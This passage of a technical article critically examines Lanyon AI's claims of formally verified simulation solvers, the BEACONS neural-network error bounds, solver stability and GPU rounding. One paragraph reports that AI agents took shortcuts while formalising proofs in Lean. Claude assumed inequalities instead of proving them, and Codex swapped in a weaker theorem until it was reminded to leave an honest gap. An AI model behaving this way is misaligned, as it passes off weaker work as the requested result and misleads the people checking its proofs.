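Only the last row deals with shocks, and it is the only one without an error bound, partly because there is little formal theory to build on. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) says the formalisation of PDE theory is still at an early stage. Its own results concern whether solutions exist for a class of linear equations that describe steady states, such as the final temperatures in a heated plate. Rocq has somewhat more formal theory. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) covers the building blocks of another popular family of methods, and cites an earlier formal proof of the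 Lax equivalence theorem, which ties convergence to stability for linear equations.

*Reusing formal Vlasov-Maxwell proofs to certify plasma solver outputs* (2026), which is in the founders' own field, uses an approach closer to Mehta's. It applies Lean proofs about the equations of a plasma to the output of two existing simulation codes, Smilei and WarpX. This avoids having to verify a large program, but each new run needs its own check.

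AI agents are now eroding what has been the main advantage of a specialised prover like the founders', that it needs no human help with each new equation. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) gave such agents written proofs from numerical analysis to translate into Lean. OpenAI's Codex took ten minutes to formalise the standard formulas for approximating second derivatives on two- and three-dimensional grids. For the convergence of the conjugate gradient method, a common way to solve large linear systems, Claude Code proved 8 of 11 lemmas and theorems in three hours. Aristotle, an AI system specialised in mathematical proof, finished the other three in six hours.

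The agents also took shortcuts. Without explicit instructions, Claude listed inequalities as assumptions of a theorem when it should have proved them. Codex couldn't prove a theorem about functions of several variables, so it proved the one-variable version instead. The team had to remind it of its instruction that "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." (In Lean, `sorry` marks a gap where a proof is missing.) Codex then left a gap, which Aristotle filled in about twelve minutes. Lean would also have accepted the weaker theorem, and Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that experts still have to check what each theorem states.

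## Neural network solvers with proved error bounds

A finite volume solver advances a simulation one time step at a time. A trained neural network can skip the steps and directly return the value of u at a given time and place. In February 2026, Gorard and colleagues extended their method to such networks with a framework called BEACONS. It generates C code that trains a network on a solver's output, and it provides a proved limit on the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between the true and computed solutions anywhere in the region.

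The limit matters most outside the training data, where networks are least reliable. A network that has learned how smoke drifts during the first second can put the smoke in the wrong place during the next. The data can't prevent this, because infinitely many functions fit the data from the first second and differ afterwards. Gorard and colleagues want their proofs to cover the later times too. But the proofs apply to the best network of a given size, which training may not find, and they don't hold at shocks.

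### Networks that learn a solution

The simplest network for one space dimension is a formula of this kind:

```
u(t,x) = b + w1*tanh(p1*t + q1*x + r1) + ... + wN*tanh(pN*t + qN*x + rN)
```

The graph of the function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Each tanh term is a neuron, and the N neurons together form a layer. Training adjusts the numbers b, w, p, q and r (the weights) in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Deeper networks feed the output of one layer into the next.

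The loss can compare the network's output with known values of u. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, instead computes the loss from the equation, without needing a solver to supply examples. For Burgers' equation, the training program differentiates the network's formula to compute ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x at many sample points. This quantity, called the residual, is zero for an exact solution. The loss adds up the squared residuals and the squared differences between the network's output and the starting data.

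The residual is undefined at a shock. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) describes standard PINNs as incompatible with solutions that contain shocks, and instead uses a network to supply the cell values of a finite volume solver. In *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, Gao, Huang and Di (2026) keep the PINN but build its loss from the weak form of the equation and an entropy condition.

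Gorard and colleagues have a different objection to PINNs. Training changes the weights gradually, and the route from one physically sensible solution to another may lead through solutions that break the laws of thermodynamics. Penalties for breaking those laws can block the route. BEACONS lets training pass through, and relies on the structure of the network for its guarantees. (The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since the mathematical part of the paper also sets up a loss based on the residual.)

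### Predicting when a shock forms

To say anything about later times, a proof needs knowledge that the training data don't contain. BEACONS gets it from characteristics, the paths along which values of u travel. For Burgers' equation, someone who moves at speed u sees u change at the rate ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x, which is zero. Each value therefore keeps its speed forever, and the value that starts at x₀ follows a straight line:

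x = x₀ + u₀(x₀) t

The experiments in the paper don't include a smooth start, but u₀ = −sin x shows how the prediction works. Values to the right of zero move left and values to the left of zero move right. The value that starts at x₀ = 1 reaches zero at time 1.19, and the one from x₀ = 0.1 gets there at 1.002. The spacing between neighbouring paths shrinks by the factor

∂x/∂x₀ = 1 − t cos x₀

which first reaches zero at x₀ = 0 and t = 1. At that moment the slope of u becomes infinite and a shock forms. For a general flux f, the time is 1 divided by the largest value of −f″(u₀)·u₀′. If that expression is never positive, no shock ever forms. This happens in advection, where f″ = 0, and in Burgers' equation when u₀ never decreases from left to right.

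Before the shock, the solution has as many continuous derivatives as the starting data, provided the flux has one more. A program can establish this without running a simulation, for times arbitrarily far beyond the training data. The result gives the prover the smoothness of the function that the network has to approximate.

### How well the best network can do

Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, give a theorem that turns smoothness into a limit on the error. If a function of d variables has n continuous derivatives, then some one-layer network with N neurons has a worst-case error of order

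N^(−n/d)

Time counts as a variable, so d is 2 for a problem in one space dimension. With n = 4, the limit is of order N⁻², so doubling the number of neurons cuts it to a quarter. The first main result of BEACONS combines this limit with the prediction from characteristics. For −sin x, the result applies at any time before 1.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor, and here the constant is crucial. The theorem covers functions whose largest value and largest derivatives, up to order n, add up to at most 1. Any other function has to be scaled down first, and the limit scaled up again afterwards. For the −sin x example, the slope at x = 0 is −1/(1 − t) and the third derivative is 1/(1 − t)⁴:

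| Time | Slope at x = 0 | Third derivative at x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | −100 | 100,000,000 |

With n = 3, a limit that covers all times up to 0.9 therefore includes a factor of more than 10,000. To cancel this factor, the network would need about 460 times as many neurons, or about 215,000 times as many if the limit covered times up to 0.99. So the full limit becomes useless well before the shock, even though the formula N^(−n/d) stays the same.

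The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the network. Mhaskar and Poggio call the estimate "blind to the process by which the approximation is accomplished". Training on the first third of a run could end with weights that are very accurate there and very inaccurate afterwards, and the theorem would still be true, because a better network exists. Gorard and colleagues write that a BEACONS network will eventually come within a bounded distance of a valid solution, given unlimited training and data. But the existence of good weights doesn't imply that training will reach them, even then, because training can settle on weights that no small change improves.

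### Composing networks around a shock

Once a shock has formed, the solution has no derivatives there and the theorem no longer helps. The second main result of BEACONS is meant to deal with this by splitting the solution into two functions, u = f(g), with one network for each. Let F and G be the networks, and let e_f and e_g be their worst-case errors. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the most that f can change per unit change in its input. Then

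```
|f(g) - F(G)|  <=  |f(g) - f(G)|  +  |f(G) - F(G)|
               <=      L * e_g    +      e_f
```

The first step adds and subtracts f(G). The two inputs of f differ by at most e_g, so its outputs differ by at most L·e_g. The inequality holds as long as e_f covers every value that G can output.

The idea is to put the shock into g and choose a very flat f. G then makes a large error at the shock, and f shrinks it. The obvious attempt, f(x) = x/100 and g = 100u, achieves nothing, because the shock in g is 100 times as high and so is the error. Gorard and colleagues discuss this failure themselves. Their answer is to make f nonlinear, by analogy with flux limiters, which also have to be nonlinear to do their job. They suggest

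f(x) = arcsinh(x)/C and g = sinh(C·u)

where C is a positive constant and L = 1/C. They claim that the error in g then grows more slowly than L shrinks.

### Why a jump defeats a continuous network

A network made of tanh functions can't closely match a shock at every point. The network is continuous, so it has almost the same value just to the left of a jump as just to the right. If the solution drops from 1 to 0, any single value is at least ½ away from one of them. In general, a continuous network has an error of at least J/2 somewhere if the solution has a jump of height J, however many neurons the network has. Composing networks doesn't avoid this error, because F(G) is also continuous.

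The same limit shows up in the formula. Since f changes by at most L per unit, g needs a jump of at least J/L to produce a jump of J in u. G misses that jump by at least J/(2L), and L·e_g is therefore at least J/2. Any flattening in f requires a taller jump in g. With arcsinh, the trade is actually a bad one. For a drop from 1 to 0:

| C | L | Height of the jump in g | Smallest possible L·e_g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
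| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 74.2 | 7.42 |

The hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, so the limit gets worse as f gets flatter. The BEACONS program tries several candidates and keeps the one with the best limit, but that limit can't be below ½ for any candidate. The analogy with flux limiters doesn't help either, because a limiter prevents false ripples beside a shock, but the worst-case error at the shock remains.

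A large worst-case error at a jump isn't necessarily a practical problem. If a network replaces a drop from 1 to 0 with a straight ramp 0.01 wide, its worst-case error is ½, but the area between the two curves is only 0.0025, which would be excellent for most purposes. Finite volume solvers smear shocks in much the same way, which is why specialists usually judge such solutions by average error. The training data also consist of one value per cell, and a steep enough continuous curve can pass through a 1 in one cell and a 0 in the next. So the half-jump limit applies to the exact solution and not strictly to errors measured on a grid. Composition may still help with average error or extrapolation. In advection, for instance, the solution depends only on x − t, so a network whose first stage had learned that combination would put the jump in the right place at any later time. But Gorard and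 colleagues prove limits on the worst-case error, the one measure that composition can do almost nothing to improve when there is a shock.

### The experiments

Gorard and colleagues tested BEACONS on three equations, each in one and two space dimensions. The initial data in all six tests contain jumps, so none of the tests meets the smoothness assumption in the theory of characteristics.

- In the advection tests, a single drop from 1 to 0 moves to the right, and a disk of height 1 moves diagonally across a square.
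- In the Burgers tests, a block of height 3 sits on a background of −1, and a disk smears out into the shape of a comet.
- For the compressible Euler equations, the tests are the Sod shock tube (a standard version of the bursting membrane) and a square divided into four regions of gas in different states.

A solver computed each run in full, using 1,024 or 2,048 cells in one dimension and 256 × 256 cells in two. The networks trained on about the first third of each run and then predicted the rest. The smaller BEACONS network had 6 layers of 64 neurons, and the larger one had 8 layers of 128. For comparison, Gorard and his co-founders trained ordinary fully connected networks of the same width and depth.

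The data for advection and Burgers' equation came from the verified Roe solvers. The Euler data came from an unverified solver, so the error bounds for those tests hold only if that solver is correct. All errors are measured against the solver's output, not the exact solution. If the Roe solver left a false jump in the Burgers data, as a plain Roe solver would, a network that reproduced the jump would still have a low measured error.

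The table gives the proved limit at jumps, the worst-case error over all frames and the L² error in the final frame. The L² error appears to be the square root of the sum of squared errors over all cells, so it reflects the whole frame and not just the worst cell.

| Test | Layers | Proved limit | Worst case, ordinary | Worst case, BEACONS | L², ordinary | L², BEACONS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
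| Advection, 1D | 6 | 0.904 | 1.076 | 0.782 | 2.54 | 1.13 |
| | 8 | 0.707 | 1.003 | 0.633 | 9.03 | 1.21 |
| Advection, 2D | 8 | 1.260 | 1.031 | 0.938 | 40.48 | 9.36 |
| Burgers, 1D | 6 | 1.484 | 1.311 | 0.974 | 15.06 | 2.17 |
| | 8 | 1.260 | 1.307 | 1.014 | 12.13 | 2.40 |
| Burgers, 2D | 8 | none | 0.654 | 0.596 | 37.42 | 2.69 |
| Euler, 1D | 6 | 0.904 | 0.444 | 0.423 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| | 8 | 0.707 | 0.452 | 0.524 | 3.00 | 0.41 |
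| Euler, 2D | 8 | 1.260 | 0.536 | 0.310 | 25.84 | 2.96 |

BEACONS has a clearly lower L² error in every row, often by a factor of five or more. In the first test, the larger ordinary network badly underestimated the speed of the jump. If the reading of L² above is right, that network's typical error per cell was 0.28, compared with 0.04 for BEACONS. In the four-region gas test, the ordinary network failed to reproduce most of the wave pattern, while BEACONS reproduced it except for some fine, finger-like instabilities.

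The worst-case errors are much closer together, and in the shock tube test the larger BEACONS network had a higher one than either ordinary network. The gas starts with a density of 1 on one side and 0.125 on the other, so half the jump is 0.44, and all four networks' worst-case errors were within 0.09 of that. Worst-case error can also be misleading. In the final frame of this test, the smaller BEACONS network missed the shock and the larger one captured it, yet their worst-case errors were 0.077 and 0.080. Their L² errors, 1.00 and 0.41, reflect the difference.

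BEACONS also conserved the total far better than the ordinary networks did. These are the errors in the final frame:

| Test | Ordinary, 6 layers | Ordinary, 8 layers | BEACONS, 6 layers | BEACONS, 8 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advection, 1D | −21.2 | −130.4 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| Burgers, 1D | 69.3 | 30.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Euler, 1D | 133.9 | 84.0 | 3.3 | −1.0 |

If these are sums over cells, the advection errors range from about 13% of the total for the larger ordinary network to 0.2% for the larger BEACONS network. A finite volume solver has only rounding error. A network that returns u directly has no fluxes to cancel, and the measurements don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these networks have "rigorous" conservation properties.

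It is hard to tell from these results why BEACONS does better. Each of its layers trains separately, on its own part of the solution and with its own loss, while the ordinary networks each train as a whole. If any of those losses uses the equation at later times, BEACONS has information that the ordinary networks lack, and its advantage may come from that rather than from composition. The experiments also leave out PINNs, which would have been a natural comparison. All the networks trained for at most 50 passes through the data, which is probably too few for an ordinary network to perform at its best.

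### One formula behind all the limits

Gorard and colleagues stress that every measured error stayed below its proved limit. But in the two advection tests that start from values of 0 and 1, a network that always outputs ½ has a worst-case error of ½. That is lower than every limit the prover found for those tests and every worst-case error BEACONS achieved in them.

All the reported limits, including separate ones for the smooth parts of some solutions, also fit a single formula to about six digits:

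limit = 4 · M^(−1/k)

M is the total number of neurons, 384 or 1,024, and k is 4, 5 or 6 depending on the problem. For example, 4 · 1,024^(−1/4) is 0.7071. According to the paper, the prover uses the flux, the starting data and the size of the network. It does not use the trained weights, so an untrained network of the same size would receive the same certificate. The constant is also suspicious because it is 4 for every problem. In the theorem of Mhaskar and Poggio, it depends on the derivatives of the solution, so it should differ between a drifting disk and a shock tube.

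The half-jump argument provides a test of the formula. In the one-dimensional Burgers test, u drops from 3 to −1 at the shock, and the drop stays that large until the end of the run. A continuous network must therefore miss the exact solution by at least 2, so the proved limits of 1.48 and 1.26 are false as bounds on the error in u. They could be true of a rescaled solution, which is probably what the founders mean, since they call the measured errors "normalized". An engineer would then need the scale to work out the error in u.

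Rescaling does not solve the problem for the advection test, which has a drop from 1 to 0. The formula gives a limit below ½ once M exceeds 4,096. For a network with 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, the limit would be 0.42, which no continuous network can satisfy. If the prover uses the same formula for larger networks, it will certify something impossible about the exact solution. Even if the formula held, the limit would shrink very slowly, and reaching 0.01 with k = 4 would take about 26 billion neurons.

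The remaining limits have problems of their own:

- For the two-dimensional Burgers test, the prover found no limit at the shock, on the grounds that the shock fades away after infinite time. The simulation stops at time 1, when the shock is still there. (The shock in the one-dimensional test would also fade away on an unlimited line, and the prover did give a limit for that one.) Gorard and colleagues then compare the network's largest error with the limit for the smooth parts, although the largest error probably occurs at the shock.
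- For the Euler equations, the limits on density are the same as for advection, because the density equation turns into advection if the gas moves at a constant velocity. In the shock tube, the gas starts at rest and part of it then speeds up to nearly the speed of sound, so this simplification removes the very effect that produces the shock. The prover still took 98,532 steps to reach a number that took 99 steps for advection.

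### Comparison with a standard solver

Hakim co-wrote the best-known criticism of this kind of research, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluids. Sixty of them broke at least one of the paper's two rules for comparisons: compare at equal accuracy or equal running time, and use an efficient standard method. A common mistake was to time a fast, rough network against a slow, precise solver, even though the solver would also have been fast and rough on a coarser grid. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the studies with stronger standard solvers, the standard solver won in seven.

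The review left out PINNs because specialists already knew that standard solvers beat them at this task, often by orders of magnitude. The BEACONS paper cites the review for its criticism of PINNs but doesn't compare its own network with a standard solver using the same amount of computation. The paper doesn't break the two rules, because it doesn't claim the network is faster, but it also doesn't establish whether anyone should use it.

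A rough count suggests that nobody should use the network in place of the solver for the one-dimensional tests. The solver for the advection test takes 512 steps on 1,024 cells, or about 524,000 cell updates, each of which can be as simple as a single multiplication. To draw one frame, the smaller network evaluates 384 neurons at 1,024 points, or about 393,000 tanh functions, each of which takes more computation than a multiplication. One frame from the network therefore takes at least as much computation as the entire simulation, even before counting the training. The solver also has to run for the first third of the simulation to supply the training data, so even if the network took no time to train or run, it could make a single run only about three times faster. Each network also learns the solution for only one set of starting data, so the next problem needs a new network.

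Advection is an especially unfavourable test. At a Courant number of 1, which the founders used, a first-order Roe solver reduces to

```
new[i] = u[i-1]
```

and moves the jump exactly one cell per step. It has no error to trade for speed, even on a coarse grid.

Networks are more promising where one training run serves many problems. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) compares standard solvers with neural operators, which are networks that take a set of starting data or forces and return the whole solution. Once trained, the neural operators were substantially faster in all three benchmarks when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but standard solvers did better in all three when higher accuracy was needed. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) likewise concludes that the best choice of solver depends on the problem and on how many times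 someone needs to solve it.

Gorard and colleagues mainly hope to use BEACONS for simulations that a standard solver can't complete. In some conditions, the stable time step becomes so short that the solver never finishes, but a network trained in easier conditions might still predict the result. Nobody could check such a prediction against a solver, so the proved error bound would be the only reason to trust it, and that bound would have to apply to the network that training actually produced.

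### Proofs about trained networks

Other groups start with a network that is already trained. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, took this approach with small Fourier neural operators, which split their input into waves, adjust the strength of each and add them up again. These steps are linear when the weights and grid are fixed. The networks' only other operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so each network is made up of linear pieces. The researchers translated each network exactly into a problem for Z3, a program that either proves a property for every allowed input or finds an input that violates it.

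Baheri and Laguna Peralta's ten networks predict how a substance drifts, spreads and decays. The total amount of the substance should never increase, but Z3 found violations of between 0.12 and 0.64 in all ten networks, where the allowed margin was 0.05. The amount should also never become negative. Z3 proved this for two networks, found violations in five, and ran out of time on the other three. The violations are as informative as the proofs, since each gives the developer a specific input on which the network fails. But the networks had only 85 to 117 parameters, and the two with proofs are linear. The researchers consider networks of practical size far beyond what this encoding can handle.

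Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, can handle much larger networks by calculating ranges instead of exact values. They start with the range of possible inputs and work out a range that is certain to contain each layer's output, including between grid points. For a fixed input, they can also find the largest possible residual of the trained network. A stability theorem for the equation then turns the residual into a limit on the error. For the Poisson equation −u″ = a on an interval of length 1, this is

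worst-case error ≤ (largest residual)/8 + (largest error at the ends)

The network had a residual of at most 0.1105, which contributes 0.0138 to the error bound. The errors at the ends raise the bound to 0.0162, and the actual error was 0.0031. BEACONS lacks this kind of guarantee, in which a better-trained network gets a lower bound.

The method's error bounds are looser for harder equations. For Burgers' equation with some viscosity, the bound on the average (L²) error was 1.02, more than 400 times the actual error of 0.0024. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, it was 18 in the worst case, against an actual error of 0.0007. The bounds on the residuals are tight, and Hsiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the stability theorems, which have to allow for the worst possible case. They also certified that a weather network with 572.5 million parameters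 forecasts at most 47.24 °C anywhere in California for one particular afternoon, though the actual temperature could be higher.

None of these error bounds applies to solutions with shocks. The method of Hsiang and colleagues needs the residual at every point, so their version of Burgers' equation includes viscosity to keep the solution smooth. A certificate for a solution with shocks would have to use the weak form of the equation, bound an average error, and rule out jumps that violate the entropy condition.

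## What Lanyon has released, and its claims of speed and cost

Lanyon AI has one public repository on GitHub, AdvectionDiffusion. It contains solvers in one, two and three dimensions for plain advection and for advection with either isotropic diffusion (equally fast in every direction) or anisotropic diffusion (faster in some directions than in others). The code avoids the problem of shocks because these equations are linear and never form them.

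### What "end-to-end" could mean

The repository's description calls the solvers "end-to-end formally verified", but doesn't specify the proof language, the properties proved or the treatment of rounding. In the abstract that Omohundro circulated, "end-to-end" means proving a limit on how far a C program's output can be from the true solution. The founders may use the term more narrowly, since the 2025 proofs by Gorard and Hakim don't cover the Gkeyll code around their solvers.

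A reader who downloads a verified solver can check most of this in the proof files. If they are Racket certificates like those of 2025, the reader also has to check the rewriting rules. In a Lean project, the command `lake build` makes Lean check the proofs, and `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms the theorem depends on. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. The equivalent command in Rocq is `Print Assumptions`. To cover rounding, the project also needs a theorem that connects the real numbers to the program's arithmetic.

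### A stability limit for diffusion

In one dimension, the advection-diffusion equation is

∂u/∂t + a ∂u/∂x = D ∂²u/∂x²

The left-hand side is the equation for drifting smoke. The right-hand side makes the smoke spread out, at a rate set by the diffusion coefficient D. With no wind, the simplest explicit scheme, meaning one that computes each new value directly from old ones, is

```
new[i] = u[i] + k * (u[i-1] - 2*u[i] + u[i+1])        k = D*dt/dx^2
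```

The three old values have weights k, 1 − 2k and k, which add up to 1. If k is at most ½, no weight is negative, and the values can't grow, for the same reason as with Lax-Friedrichs. The time step can be at most dx²/(2D). For D = 1 and cells 0.1 wide, the limit is 0.01/2 = 0.005. With a time step of 0.006, a ripple that alternates from cell to cell is multiplied by 1 − 4k = −1.4 at every step, and after 50 steps it is 20 million times its original height.

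Halving the cell width cuts the time-step limit to a quarter, so a three-dimensional run needs 8 times as many cells and 4 times as many steps. Programs often avoid this limit. In PyOED, a Python package from Argonne National Laboratory, the *Advection-Diffusion Models* default to D = 0.1, cells 0.02 wide and a time step of 0.01, which is five times the limit for the scheme above. A solver with those settings needs either shorter internal steps or an implicit scheme, which solves a system of linear equations to find all the new values at once. Implicit schemes can be stable for any time step, but a complete proof then has to cover the code that solves the system.

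Wind makes the limit stricter. With a = 1 and the same grid, a solver that takes its advection flux from the left-hand cell becomes

```
new[i] = (c + k)*u[i-1] + (1 - c - 2*k)*u[i] + k*u[i+1]
```

where c is the Courant number. Advection alone would allow time steps of up to 0.1, and diffusion alone up to 0.005. Together they need c + 2k to be at most 1, which allows only 0.00476. At 0.005 the alternating ripple grows by 10% per step, although each half of the solver passes its own test. A prover that checked the two terms separately would approve this solver.

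A stable solver can also spread the smoke far too much. Suppose D is 0.01 and the time step is 0.05. The solver is stable, conserves the total and never produces a negative value, but the smoke spreads as if D were 0.035 because the advection part adds blurring. Of the proofs discussed so far, only a bound on the error would reveal this.

### When diffusion depends on direction

SimPEG's *Advection-Diffusion Equation* gives the general form for several dimensions, for a fluid that doesn't compress. With w for the wind and s for any source of smoke, it is

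∂u/∂t = ∇·(D∇u) − w·∇u + s

Here ∇u is the list of slopes of u in each direction, and ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. D is a single number in isotropic diffusion and a matrix in anisotropic diffusion, with the entries Dxx, Dxy, Dxy and Dyy in two dimensions. The founders know this problem from fusion research, where heat can move along a magnetic field a million times more easily than across it.

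If the field runs along the grid, Dxy is zero and the solver can treat the two directions separately. If it runs at 45 degrees and nothing diffuses across it, all four entries of D are ½. The usual formula for the Dxy terms uses the four cells that touch a cell at its corners, and gives two of them the weight −dt/(4dx²), which is negative however short the time step is. With cells 0.1 wide and a time step of 0.002, if one cell holds 1 and the rest are empty, two of its neighbours hold −0.05 after one step. The scheme is stable at that time step, so a program can be correctly proved stable and still predict negative amounts of smoke.

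In this case the solver could avoid negative values by passing smoke directly between diagonal neighbours. For a field at 10 degrees, it would need to use cells farther away or a limiter, and a limiter would make the scheme nonlinear and harder to analyse.

The prover also has to check that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. If a user enters 1 for Dxx and Dyy and 2 for Dxy, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Because of the negative eigenvalue, the smoke gathers into clumps in one direction when it should spread, and shorter ripples grow faster. In one dimension, the prover only has to check that D isn't negative. A full error bound for the anisotropic solver would therefore be a respectable result, and the repository is much better evidence for the company's method if it contains one.

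### From linear equations to rockets and reactors

Linear diffusion describes how heat spreads through a solid turbine blade, and nuclear engineers use a diffusion equation with extra terms to approximate how neutrons behave in a reactor. But most hard problems in the company's markets of aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy involve at least one difficulty that these equations leave out.

In a linear equation, the sum of two solutions is also a solution, so a mathematician can study one ripple at a time. This is why the factor of −1.4 above was enough to rule out a time step. Burgers' equation contains the nonlinear term u². The square of sin x is ½(1 − cos 2x), which contains a ripple half as long. Each ripple therefore creates shorter ones, and studying one ripple alone is not enough to predict what the solver will do.

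In turbulence this continues down to tiny eddies. By a standard estimate, resolving them all takes about Re^(3/4) cells in each direction, where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the flow's momentum with its viscosity. For an aircraft wing Re can be 10 million, which gives 5.6 million billion cells in three dimensions. Storing one 64-bit number per cell would take about 45,000 terabytes. Engineers therefore replace the small eddies with approximate formulas, many of which contain constants fitted to measurements. A proof can establish that a program follows such a formula, but experiments are needed to tell whether the formula suits a particular engine.

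Real machines also have curved surfaces, which cut some grid cells into slivers. If one cell is a hundredth of the normal width, the time step limit for an explicit diffusion method drops from 0.005 to 0.0000005, and a run takes 10,000 times as many steps. Programmers avoid this by merging slivers with their neighbours or treating them separately, and that code needs its own proof.

Large simulations run on many processors, each with its own part of the grid. Neighbouring processors exchange the values along their shared border at every step. If one mistakenly uses a value from the previous step, the two sides compute different fluxes, and smoke appears or vanishes at the border. The proof of conservation assumes a single flux there, so it doesn't cover this error.

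### Seconds, tokens and new algorithms

In its press release, Lanyon AI claims that the agent can "conjure simulations of complex physical systems" in seconds. This could refer to writing the program or to running it. A three-dimensional gas simulation with 1,000 cells along each side and 10,000 time steps needs 10 trillion cell updates, which would take nearly three hours at a billion updates per second. The claim is plausible for writing a solver or for running a small simulation.

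The claim of low cost is reasonable because a specification in a small language is much shorter than a C program. If the specification takes 100 tokens and the program 5,000, the specification uses one-fiftieth as many. But current models usually also produce reasoning before they answer. If choosing the physics takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning in both cases, the totals are 20,100 and 25,000, a saving of about a fifth. Failed attempts also add to the cost. A general model can also avoid writing 5,000 tokens of C by calling an existing library such as Clawpack in a few lines.

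Producing a new algorithm in this field is easier than producing a good one. Sweby's bounds give a range of allowed values at each r, so any weighted average of two valid limiters, such as 30% minmod and 70% superbee, is also valid. A program could generate thousands of these with proofs and never improve on van Leer's limiter. To call a new algorithm state of the art, the company would have to show that it gives a smaller error than the best existing methods for the same computing time. The press release names no algorithm that the agent has invented.

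### What a fair comparison would measure

The company's website has a section for research notes, where it could publish such results. As of early December 2026, no customer appears to have identified itself publicly, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the agent. In *Our Vision*, Gorard sets out a research plan, not evidence of speed or cost.

The models Lanyon chose for comparison are no longer the newest. On 6 October, seven weeks after the launch, the independent testing firm Vals AI listed Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as the top three on its page *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. The firm reports a score, cost, response time and token use, which are also the right basic measures for Lanyon. But its tests cover fields such as finance and software, so its scores give little indication of how well a model writes a gas solver.

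A speed comparison needs more detail than the name "GPT-5.6", including how much input the model was given. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured how long two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, took to begin an answer with reasoning switched off. For both, each additional block of input added more delay than the one before, while for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 the delay grew roughly in proportion to the input. A test that made GPT-5.6 read a long program first could therefore make Lanyon's short specifications look especially fast by comparison.

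The quality of the test questions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts review answers to six physics benchmarks. Faulty grading, wrong reference solutions or unclear questions explained most of the reviewed answers that were first marked wrong. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The corrected scores exclude questions the experts couldn't repair, and all the questions have a final answer that a grader can check, unlike most engineering work. Still, a company that compared its agent with a rival's original scores would make the rival look much worse than it is.

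The model that Lanyon is compared with should also have proof tools. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code on Clever, a set of programming problems that require a specification and a proof in Lean. They judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. These aren't physics problems, but the result makes it unreasonable to compare Lanyon only with a model that writes unverified C.

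For tasks, a tester could start with LDA1020's *CodePDE*, a public collection that includes an evaluator for advection solvers, a blank template and a reference solver labelled as exact. Gas flows with shocks and curved walls should follow, set by engineers who don't work for either company. Every system should get the same request in ordinary language and have to reach the same accuracy. The cost should include failed attempts, proofs and the simulation itself, as well as the requests for which the system returns nothing:

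cost per correct solver = average cost per request / share of requests solved correctly

Without a success rate, readers can't use the company's claim of a "tiny fraction" of the cost to work out the cost per correct solver. Suppose, hypothetically, that Lanyon costs $0.10 per request and a general model costs $2. If Lanyon solves 4% of the requests and the general model solves 80%, both cost $2.50 per correct solver, despite the twentyfold difference in price per request.

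### What a proof about a GPU kernel has to state

GPU kernels are harder to prove correct than the press release suggests, because making one faster often changes its answer. A graphics processor runs thousands of small calculations at once. It adds up a long list of numbers by splitting the list into parts, adding each part separately and then combining the results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

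The effect is large in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that adds 1,024 ones in sequence gets stuck at 256. If it adds the ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets 2, 4, 8 and finally the correct total, 1,024. Most kernels avoid getting stuck at 256 by keeping the running total in a 32-bit format, where the total gets stuck at 16,777,216 instead.

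Whether these two programs are equivalent depends on the theorem:

| What the proof states | Are the two sums equivalent? |
| --- | --- |
| Both compute the same formula over the real numbers | Yes, although one returns 256 and the other 1,024 |
| Both return the same bits for every input | No, and most other reorderings fail too |
| Both stay within a stated distance of the exact sum | It depends on the distance |

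The third kind of statement is the most useful for reordered sums. For positive numbers, a standard bound on the relative error is the most roundings any input can go through, times the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 1/256 in bfloat16. Adding 1,024 numbers in sequence puts an input through up to 1,023 roundings, so the bound is about 400%, too large to be useful. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number remains, puts each input through 10 roundings, so the bound is about 4%. If the list also contains negative numbers, the bound is relative to the sum of all the numbers' absolute values, so it can be far larger than the answer when the numbers nearly cancel.

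The founders' 2025 prover was meant to reject any regrouping of sums. Under that rule, an agent could still make a kernel faster by changing how it moves data through memory, but it couldn't use the parallel sum above. To allow regrouping, Lanyon would need to prove error bounds. The company has not published a kernel or said which kind of equivalence it proves.

In AI inference, even a small error bound may not guarantee the same output. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and in the simplest setting it picks the token with the highest score. If the bound on each score is 0.01 and the top two scores differ by 0.005, the model may pick a different token when it uses the faster kernel, and the rest of the text can then be completely different. The choice is certain to stay the same only if the gap between the top two scores is more than twice the bound.

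## Whether the specification says what the engineer meant

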